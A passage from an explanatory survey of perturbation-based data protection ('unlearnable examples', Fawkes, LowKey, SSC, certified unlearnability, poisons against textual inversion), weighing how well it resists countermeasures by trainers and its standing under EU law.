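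BAIT also worked when the trainer's network had different pretraining. Noise optimised against an ImageNet network limited CIFAR-10 accuracy to 20.58% for a network pretrained on CIFAR-100 and 9.75% for one pretrained on house numbers. But strong compression combined with pretraining defeats BAIT: with JPEG at quality 10, accuracy was 68.08%, against 73.95% for clean images compressed in the same way. BAIT also uses the same pattern for every image in a class, so it is as easy to expose as other class-wise noise.

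### Freezing the early layers

Trainers often keep some pretrained layers fixed, which saves computation. Wang, Ni and colleagues tested this with a ResNet-18, whose layers form four consecutive blocks. They loaded pretrained weights, froze two of the blocks and trained the rest on protected CIFAR-10.

| Training data | From scratch | Last two blocks frozen | First two blocks frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
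| Clean images | 93.40% | 93.42% | 90.54% |
| Error-minimising noise | 18.47% | 43.15% | 64.93% |
| NTGA | 11.83% | 14.57% | 67.12% |
| Robust error-minimising noise | 17.25% | 24.83% | 45.76% |
| Autoregressive noise | 13.91% | 12.41% | 79.27% |

Freezing the early blocks weakens the protection far more than freezing the late ones. With autoregressive noise, a trainer who freezes the first two blocks gets within about eleven points of the accuracy reached on clean data with the same blocks frozen. *When Priors Backfire* similarly found that freezing either of the first two blocks raised accuracy for several poisons.

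To find out why, Wang, Ni and colleagues compared each layer's output for a clean image with its output for the protected copy. In a network trained from scratch on protected data, the difference grew from layer to layer. In the first two blocks of the frozen network, the cosine similarity between the outputs stayed above 0.98, so the later layers received almost the same signal from both images. Their explanation is that early layers trained on natural images respond mainly to smooth, low-frequency patterns, which hold most of the energy in such images, while the perturbations have relatively more energy at middle and high frequencies.

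That account is incomplete, because ordinary adversarial examples also have fine-grained perturbations and fool networks with every layer frozen. Pretrained layers therefore can't block fine detail in general. Error-minimising noise also fails here, although it is fairly smooth according to Liu, Zhao and Larson. A simpler reading of the measurements is that a network trained from scratch can learn early-layer detectors for the shortcut and amplify it, whereas frozen layers can't adapt. A perturbation not designed for those particular layers would then have little effect.

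A protector who knows exactly which pretrained weights the trainer uses can exploit them. Perturbations computed for one published set of ImageNet weights held the trainer's accuracy to 28% or less in the best configuration. When the trainer used other weights, accuracy rose to 45% or more.

### Shallow semantic camouflage

Wang, Ni and colleagues therefore tried to make perturbations that pass through pretrained early layers in general. Their method, shallow semantic camouflage (SSC), changes how the surrogate trains:

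$$\min_\theta\ L(f_\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)+\lambda\,\big\lVert G(g_\theta(x+\delta))-G(g_{\text{ref}}(x))\big\rVert^2$$

- g_θ gives the output of the surrogate's early layers, and g_ref gives that of a fixed reference network.
- G is the Gram matrix, a table of how strongly each pair of channels in that output responds together. It captures texture but not the position of objects.
- λ sets the weight of the penalty.

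After a few such training steps, the protector changes δ to lower the surrogate's ordinary loss, as with error-minimising noise, and then resets the surrogate to its earlier state. The penalty is used only when training the surrogate. It keeps the early layers' responses to the protected image close to the reference network's responses to the clean original, so the perturbation has to work through layers like those a trainer might freeze.

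In the main test, the trainer froze only the input layer and first block. The table gives accuracy with ImageNet weights. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of small images.

| Dataset | Error-minimising noise | NTGA | Robust error-minimising noise | SSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 65.19% | 66.77% | 50.42% | 32.96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 64.27% | 51.95% | 40.66% | 24.39% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 57.18% | 52.84% | 49.35% | 31.56% |

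SSC is clearly the strongest of these, but the frozen layers still weaken it, as accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 32.96% with them and 12.34% when the network is trained from scratch. A trainer can weaken the protection further by pretraining a network with extra classifiers attached to its early layers, which forces those layers to learn features related to the object's class. The strongest version of this pretraining raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 55.29% for SSC and 80.57% for error-minimising noise. Pretraining a network takes much more work than downloading one, so few trainers would do it for a small dataset.

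Neither pretraining study tested adversarial poisoning or SEP, so this section has no figures for the strongest poisons against ordinary training. Both methods compute perturbations against fully trained networks, and pretrained layers may respond more to these than to the noise in these tables, though the weight-specific results are a reason to doubt it. Neither study compared BAIT with SSC. BAIT's 14.40% comes from a network in which every layer trains, so it is not comparable with SSC's 32.96%.

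### Pretraining combined with clean data

In practice, a trainer may have both a pretrained network and some clean images. *When Priors Backfire* also covers this case, using a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 as the dataset. Training on the full clean set gave 84.10% accuracy.

| Share of clean images | Clean part only | With error-minimising noise | With the game-theoretic poison | With BAIT |
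|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 61.82% | 23.17% | 14.40% |
| 10% | 67.57% | 77.28% | 74.50% | 71.88% |
| 20% | 73.88% | 80.52% | 78.18% | 74.95% |
| 50% | 80.02% | 83.04% | 81.79% | 81.11% |

The game-theoretic poison holds the network to 23% accuracy in the first row, but with 5,000 clean images the network reaches 74.5%. The protected images contribute seven points of that, and the clean images the rest. With error-minimising noise, the protected images add almost ten points, more than half of what they would have added if they were clean. With BAIT the share is about a quarter, similar to adversarial poisoning in Fowl and colleagues' experiment from scratch.

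### Other tasks

Perturbations made for classification also transfer unevenly to other tasks. *When Priors Backfire* measured this for segmentation on Pascal VOC, a set of labelled photographs, in a comparison that included UnSeg, a generator designed for segmentation. The score is the area where an object's predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area of their union.

| Object | Clean | BAIT | Synthetic separable noise | UnSeg |
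|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane | 80.9% | 40.0% | 41.3% | 30.5% |
| Bicycle | 35.6% | 49.0% | 50.2% | 16.4% |
| Bird | 84.4% | 60.4% | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| Boat | 65.8% | 44.6% | 46.9% | 19.1% |
| Bottle | 74.7% | 53.5% | 57.1% | 40.4% |

BAIT lowers the average over these five objects from 68% to about 50%, though the score for bicycles rises. Synthetic noise, which needs no surrogate, does almost as well. UnSeg lowers the average to 33%, so a protector who expects the data to be used for segmentation should use a method made for that task.

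In *How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?*, Ye, Su and Qian (2025) found even less protection when a network learns several tasks at once. They used Taskonomy, a collection of indoor photographs with labels for many tasks, and trained one network on scene classification, depth estimation, segmentation and keypoint detection. Error-minimising noise, autoregressive noise and one-pixel changes affected performance on all four tasks, including classification, about as little as random noise did. Noise optimised jointly for two tasks also failed, whether or not the tasks were similar.

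They suggest that the tasks pull the same parameters in different directions, which makes it hard for one perturbation to spoil every task. A more basic reason may be that a pattern that gives away the scene's label contains no information about how far each wall is from the camera. The network therefore has to learn from the picture to estimate depth, and the classifier can then use what the network has learned.

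Ye and colleagues also propose a measure of whether a network is still learning from protected data. They slightly perturb the weights of one layer at a time and record the largest change in the training loss. A layer counts as learnable if this change exceeds a threshold taken from clean training, and the score is the average number of learnable layers relative to clean training. On CIFAR-10, error-minimising noise scored 0.19 and adversarial poisoning scored 1.64, so they don't consider adversarial poisoning truly unlearnable. The measure is unreliable on larger images. On a hundred ImageNet classes, five of the six poisons scored above 1, although no network trained on them exceeded 5% accuracy.

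For adversarial poisoning, though, the score agrees with an experiment by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, in which a new last layer raised a poisoned network's accuracy from 8% to 70%. Adversarially poisoned pictures might therefore help a trainer who needs general visual features for another task, even though a classifier trained directly on them is useless.

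## What this means for someone protecting data

The protector acts only once, before release, so the trainer can choose a countermeasure at any time afterwards. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You from Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that poisoning therefore fails as a protection, at least for photographs of faces.

### One release against every later model

Researchers usually test a poison as a single-round game, in which the protector perturbs the data and the trainer trains on it. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe a game with many rounds. In each round, people upload new pictures, the trainer adds them to its collection, and both sides may change their methods, but pictures from earlier rounds do not change.

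Someone protecting pictures needs a perturbation that works against all models for as long as the pictures are useful. If a trainer in 2026 finds a training method that resists every perturbation in use before 2024, they can train only on pictures from before 2024, and a stronger perturbation released in 2027 will not protect those pictures. Pictures of faces can stay useful for a long time, because a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30.

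A trainer can exploit this position without knowing anything about the perturbation, by waiting for better models. A trainer who knows which tool people use can run other pictures through it and train a model to resist its perturbations. Tools meant for the public are easy to obtain, but protectors usually can't query the trainer's model to check whether their perturbation worked. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also worry that these tools create false security, since people may post photographs they would otherwise have kept offline.

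### Tests on Fawkes and LowKey

Fawkes, released in July 2020, had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. LowKey, a similar tool with a web page, was published in January 2021. Both make adversarial examples against known face-recognition networks, so that the features of a perturbed photo lie far from those of the person's ordinary photos.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested them on more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. They treated one celebrity at a time as the user and perturbed the 70% of that person's pictures that the trainer would collect. The system used a pretrained network to compute features for every photo, then gave each unperturbed test photo the name attached to the collected photo with the closest features. Averaged over 20 users, the system using the WebFace network misidentified protected users in 55–77% of test photos and unprotected users in 8%.

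A trainer with access to a public protection tool can train a model to withstand it. The researchers ran photos of 265 celebrities through the tools and fine-tuned WebFace to recognise each person from both the original and the altered photos. Protected users then had no higher error rates than anyone else. *Data Poisoning is Hitting a Wall* (ICLR Blogposts) gives the error rate as 5–8%. This method is easier than adversarial training, where the perturbation changes as the network learns. BridgePure, described in the section on purification, also relies on access to a public tool.

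The trainer can also detect perturbed photos and discard them. A detector trained on 25 people's pictures found 99.8% of the perturbed photos of 20 other people, and 99.8% of the photos it flagged were perturbed. A detector trained only on Fawkes found LowKey's perturbations equally well, but one trained only on LowKey found 44% of Fawkes's.

**A trainer who waits.** The researchers also tried networks that nobody had trained to resist the tools.

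| Tool | Networks it fooled | Networks it did not fool |
|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 (July 2020) | WebFace, its own surrogate | All the others tested |
| Fawkes 1.0 (April 2021) | Celeb1M, its own surrogate, and four older networks | MagFace, fine-tuned CLIP |
| LowKey (January 2021) | All the conventional face networks, including MagFace | Fine-tuned CLIP |

Fawkes 1.0 gave a 100% error rate on Celeb1M. When half of a user's photos carried the old version and half the new one, the error rate was 6%, so upgrading did not restore protection for people who had used the old version. A single unperturbed photo online also greatly weakened the protection.

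These tests show less about the effect of waiting than they seem to. The tools failed against networks their designers hadn't used, but a trainer could have had those networks almost at once. MagFace appeared in March 2021, a month before Fawkes 1.0, and OpenAI released CLIP, a general image model, in the same month as LowKey. Fine-tuning CLIP on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues restored much of that resistance by averaging the fine-tuned and original weights, which gave 92% accuracy on clean photos and a 16% error rate under LowKey, twice the rate on clean photos. They answer the objection about accuracy by running MagFace first and the more resistant network only when MagFace finds no close match. Fewer than 2% of clean photos went through both networks, and overall accuracy at least matched MagFace's.

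In a separate experiment spanning five years of image classifiers, the researchers made adversarial examples against four classifiers from 2015 or earlier, with a bound of 16/255. On these examples, accuracy fell from 76% to 8% for a network from December 2015, but only from 83% to 57% for a vision transformer from 2020. The trend is uneven, since a network from 2019 scored 26%, lower than the 49% of one from 2018.

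### How much carries over to other poisons

Anyone who releases protected data has to choose the protection first, and a trainer can keep the data in case someone later finds a way around it. Adversarial poisoning appeared in 2021 and image shortcut squeezing in 2023, so a trainer who had stored poisoned CIFAR-10 images for two years could recover most of their value for training by saving them as low-quality JPEGs.

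The experiments on faces apply less well to adversarial poisoning. Fawkes and LowKey mislead a trained network that compares stored photos, so a better network can defeat them. Adversarial poisoning instead acts on a network while it trains, and in earlier tests a poison could be strong without fooling many other networks. Someone protecting data therefore needs to know whether a newer kind of network can learn from an old poison. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, trained a ResNet-18 and a small vision transformer, ViT-Tiny, on adversarial poisons.

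| Dataset | ResNet-18, clean | ResNet-18, poisoned | ViT-Tiny, clean | ViT-Tiny, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.50% | 9.10% | 77.57% | 35.13% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.86% | 7.05% | 45.53% | 20.41% |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 63.42% | 6.38% | 37.52% | 17.80% |

The transformer still lost more than half its accuracy on every dataset, so they overstate the result when they call the poison ineffective against it. Changing the architecture alone isn't enough to overcome the poison here. New countermeasures and pretrained networks help the trainer much more, and Wang, Ni and colleagues observe that unauthorised trainers typically start from pretrained weights.

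Defenders of perturbation can accept the argument about the order of moves and still want the tools. The ICLR Blogposts article agrees that legislation is the better long-term answer, but favours a technical stopgap in the meantime because legislation moves slowly and differs between countries. Three other replies rest more on reasoning than on experiments.

To get around the protection, a trainer has to suspect the perturbation, choose a countermeasure and usually give up some accuracy. A trainer with plenty of unprotected pictures may not bother, which is enough for an owner who only wants to be left out of the training set. That owner also gets what they want if the trainer detects the perturbed images and discards them. For a person hiding from face recognition, however, detection helps the trainer pick out the clean photos.

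Another argument for using the protection is that many scrapers are careless. They probably are, but careless handling can also remove the protection, for example when a website recompresses pictures or a trainer downloads a pretrained network to save time. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues add that scraped collections will often contain perturbed and unperturbed photos of the same person, so a network may become robust to the perturbations without anyone intending it.

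The best reply to the argument against Fawkes is that it depends on faces changing slowly, whereas some data soon lose their value. A shop's pictures of this season's stock may be worth little to a competitor in two years, so a perturbation that works for one year gives the shop most of the protection it needs. But it is hard to predict how long a given perturbation will work, and adversarial training already worked against adversarial poisoning when Fowl and colleagues published it.

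### Certificates of unlearnability

A guarantee covering future models would answer the objection directly. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, presented at the security conference NDSS in 2025, take a step towards one. They would like to know the highest clean test accuracy that any network could reach after training on the protected data. Nobody can compute that, so they certify a limit for networks whose parameters lie near those of a surrogate:

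1. Train a surrogate on the protected images, and call its parameters θ̂.
2. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to every parameter and measure the noisy network's accuracy on clean images. Do this 1,000 times.
3. Sort the 1,000 accuracies and take the one at quantile q̄, plus a small margin for sampling error.

The quantile is

$$\bar q=\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\right)$$

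where Φ is the normal distribution function from the two-class example. The certificate then applies to any centre within distance η of θ̂, where distance is the ℓ2 norm of the difference between the parameters. If someone adds the same kind of noise around that centre, the resulting network's clean accuracy is no higher than the certified value with probability at least q.

Wang, Xue and colleagues use q = 0.9. With σ = 0.8 and η = 1, the sum in the brackets is 1.28 + 1.25 = 2.53, and q̄ is 0.994, so the certified value comes from the top few of the 1,000 accuracies. Moving the centre by η shifts the noise by η/σ standard deviations, and the higher quantile allows for the worst possible shift of that size.

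They also make error-minimising noise designed to lower the certified value, optimising it while random noise disturbs the surrogate's parameters. They use one perturbation per class because surrogates trained with a separate perturbation for each image did not converge well. At η = 1, certified accuracy was 13.7% on CIFAR-10, 1.5% on CIFAR-100 and 1.6% on a hundred ImageNet classes, all close to random guessing.

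The certified set contains few of the networks a trainer would produce. Wang, Xue and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18s on their protected CIFAR-10 and found that corresponding parameters differed between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. Over 11 million parameters, that puts two runs about 33 apart, while the certified radius is 1. They reply that the added noise reaches much further than the radius, so it could produce any of these networks. This is true, but noise with σ = 0.25 typically lands about 830 from its centre, so a trained network would be a very unusual draw, and a guarantee about 90% of draws may not cover it.

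The table compares the certified values for CIFAR-10 at η = 1 with the accuracies that Zhang, Xia and colleagues measured on trained networks two years later, and the comparison confirms the problem.

| Perturbation | Certified accuracy | ResNet-18 trained on it | DenseNet-121 trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xue and colleagues | 13.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Error-minimising, one per class | 14.3% | 13.3% | 17.2% |
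| One-pixel shortcut | 13.7% | 32.9% | 33.4% |

The one-pixel shortcut has almost the same certificate as the new perturbations but protects the data far less. On the hundred ImageNet classes, a ResNet-18 reached 14.5% accuracy on the new perturbations, while the certificate was 1.6%, though the two experiments may have used different classes. A vision transformer reached 23.7% on CIFAR-100, where the certificate was 1.5%. Its parameters don't correspond to a ResNet-18's, so a certificate computed around a ResNet-18 can't cover it. Zhang, Xia and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the certificates, acknowledge that the certified value may be far below the accuracy a trainer can achieve.

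To measure this gap, Wang, Xue and colleagues used what they call a recovery attack, fine-tuning networks on a fifth of the clean CIFAR-10 training images while limiting how far the parameters could move. The accuracy of their own surrogate, which had been trained with noisy parameters, rose only from 10.7% to 13.0%, and to 15.3% when they fine-tuned it on the test images to approximate the best case. But a network trained normally on the same protected images rose from 11.6% to 72.4%, with most of the gain coming when the parameters moved no more than a distance of 1.

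The recovery gives the trainer no advantage over using the clean images alone. As the section on partly protected data showed, a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 does better than the recovered network. But the recovery shows that a useful network can lie very close to a poisoned one, so a low certificate for one surrogate is weak evidence about the others.

The set is hard to widen. A larger σ allows a larger η, but too much noise ruins nearly every network, which lowers the certified value without improving the protection. A protector without the trainer's test set must also add a margin, about five points for a sample of 5,000 images.

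The Bayes-error method of Zhang, Sun and colleagues has a different weakness, which is that its theorem is correct but gives no useful assurance for images. Under the theorem, the estimated Bayes error approaches the true one as the number of images n grows, with an error term proportional to 1/√(nσᵈ), where σ is the width of the similarity function and d is the number of dimensions. With σ = 0.5 and 512 features per image, √σᵈ is about 10⁻⁷⁷, so no dataset is large enough to compensate.

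### Image generators

Artists usually worry about generators that imitate their style, and the results for classifiers only partly apply to this case. *When and Where do Data Poisons Attack Textual Inversion?* (Styborski, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies textual inversion, a common way of teaching a generator something new from a few pictures. This method keeps the generator fixed and learns only an embedding, a list of numbers that stands for a new word the user can put into prompts.

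The poisons against it resemble adversarial poisoning. The protector holds a diffusion model fixed and changes the picture within a bound to raise the model's loss, which is the error in predicting the noise added to the picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\kappa}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\,\big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z'_t,t)-\epsilon\big\rVert^2$$

Here κ is the perturbation bound, ε is the added noise, ε_θ is the model's prediction of that noise, and z′ₜ is the compressed, perturbed picture after t steps of noising. This formula has no class label, so the explanation based on frog features with the label "cat" has no direct counterpart here. Zhang, Xia and colleagues also note that the gradient-free shortcuts used against classifiers are hard to extend to generation.

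Styborski and colleagues found that the poison's effect varies with the noise level. When t is high, the input is almost pure noise, and the model can predict the noise well by returning its input. The loss and its gradient are then close to zero, so the gradient gives little guidance in the search for a perturbation. They measured the loss of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned pictures at 21 noise levels. The poison raised the loss at low and middle levels and left it unchanged at high ones. Maps of the new word's influence also showed that the poison shifted learning from the object to other parts of the picture.

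Their countermeasure, Safe-Zone Training, is based on these findings. The trainer compresses the pictures as JPEG, trains only at high noise levels, and computes the loss only on the part of the picture that contains the object. JPEG compression alone was not enough, although it was against adversarial poisoning on CIFAR-10. The three steps together worked better than earlier countermeasures against six poisons, and the resulting models generated pictures about as good as those from models trained on clean data.

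The artist is therefore at the same disadvantage as the owner of a classification dataset, because both must publish their data before the trainer chooses a countermeasure. Full protection is more realistic for the artist, since a person imitating a style may train only on that artist's pictures. But the imitator needs only a few pictures, so a few unprotected ones are enough to defeat the protection. A purifier such as BridgePure also needs only a handful of pairs of protected and unprotected versions of the same picture. Accuracy figures for classifiers can't predict how well a generator will imitate a painting, and experiments on textual inversion don't show whether perturbed pictures would affect a generator trained from scratch on a huge collection.

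### Three kinds of protector

The evidence looks quite different depending on who owns the images.

| | Platform | Company releasing a dataset | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images it can perturb | All new uploads | The whole release | Their own photos |
| Clean data for a surrogate | Plenty | Plenty | Little, so a published model |
| How a trainer gets matching pairs | Uploads pictures and downloads them again | Needs leaked originals | Uses the same public tool |
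| Main weakness | Copies made before protection began | Clean pictures of the same things elsewhere | Old photos, and photos by other people |

**A platform** comes closest to the conditions in most experiments. It should perturb pictures after compressing them, because compression can weaken the protection. It can improve its method for new uploads, but scrapers keep the copies they already have. Its hardest problem is that any user can upload clean pictures and download the protected versions, and these pairs can be used to learn how to remove the protection.

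**A company releasing a dataset** has the best chance of protecting it. It can optimise all the perturbations together, test them against the usual countermeasures before release and keep the originals private. Without a public tool for adding the perturbations, a trainer can't easily make pairs of clean and perturbed pictures to learn how to remove them. Wang, Xue and colleagues suggest giving legitimate users the perturbations to subtract, but if each class has only one pattern, a single leak would expose the whole release. Protection is most useful when few similar pictures exist elsewhere, since a trainer can find other pictures of common subjects such as cats and trucks. Requiring users to log in or sign a licence, where possible, restricts access more directly than a perturbation does.

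**One person with a few photos** has the weakest position. In the face experiment by Fowl and colleagues, the protector could perturb every photo of the people it protected, but many people already have clean photos online, and their friends post more. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues point out that a trainer can collect pictures from before the first face-protection tools and match new photos against those. A tool like LowKey may for a while protect someone who has no earlier photos online. Anyone who would be in danger if a system recognised them is safer not posting the picture.

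### What the law adds

Perturbed images may also matter legally, at least in the European Union. Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved this use in an appropriate manner, such as by machine-readable means for online content. The reservation does not apply to research organisations mining for scientific research, which Article 3 covers separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to honour machine-readable reservations and to publish summaries of their training content.

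A perturbation is unlikely to count as such a reservation, because it is meant to escape notice and doesn't express a choice about mining. The face experiments show that software can detect some perturbations, but finding one shows only that somebody used a tool. No court appears to have ruled on this. The July 2025 version of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models commits signatories to follow robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers what they may visit, and other recognised machine-readable signals such as metadata. It does not list perturbations. An owner who wants to reserve the right should use one of those signals as well.

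The case for treating a perturbation as a technological protection measure is better but still uncertain. Article 6 of the 2001 copyright directive protects technology designed to prevent or restrict acts the rightholder has not authorised, and its examples include encryption, scrambling "or other transformation of the work". A perturbation does transform the work, but it only makes a copy less useful for training. Anyone can still copy the picture, and copying is the act that copyright controls. The measure must also be effective, which is hard to argue if saving the picture as a JPEG defeats it. Trainers break the rule only if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that they are circumventing the measure, so routine compression would probably not break it. No court appears to have decided this either. The code commits signatories not to circumvent effective technological measures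 when they crawl the web, but it doesn't settle whether a perturbation is one.

People can also ask for their personal data to be deleted under the EU's data protection regulation, and perturbations may complicate this. Zhang, Xia and colleagues tried three methods of removing data from trained networks without full retraining. In classes that were 90% protected and 10% clean, each method either removed the protected images less thoroughly than retraining or harmed the rest of the model. Fine-tuning with badly chosen settings raised the network's accuracy on the clean originals. Someone who perturbs their photographs and later asks for their removal has good reason to ask for retraining.
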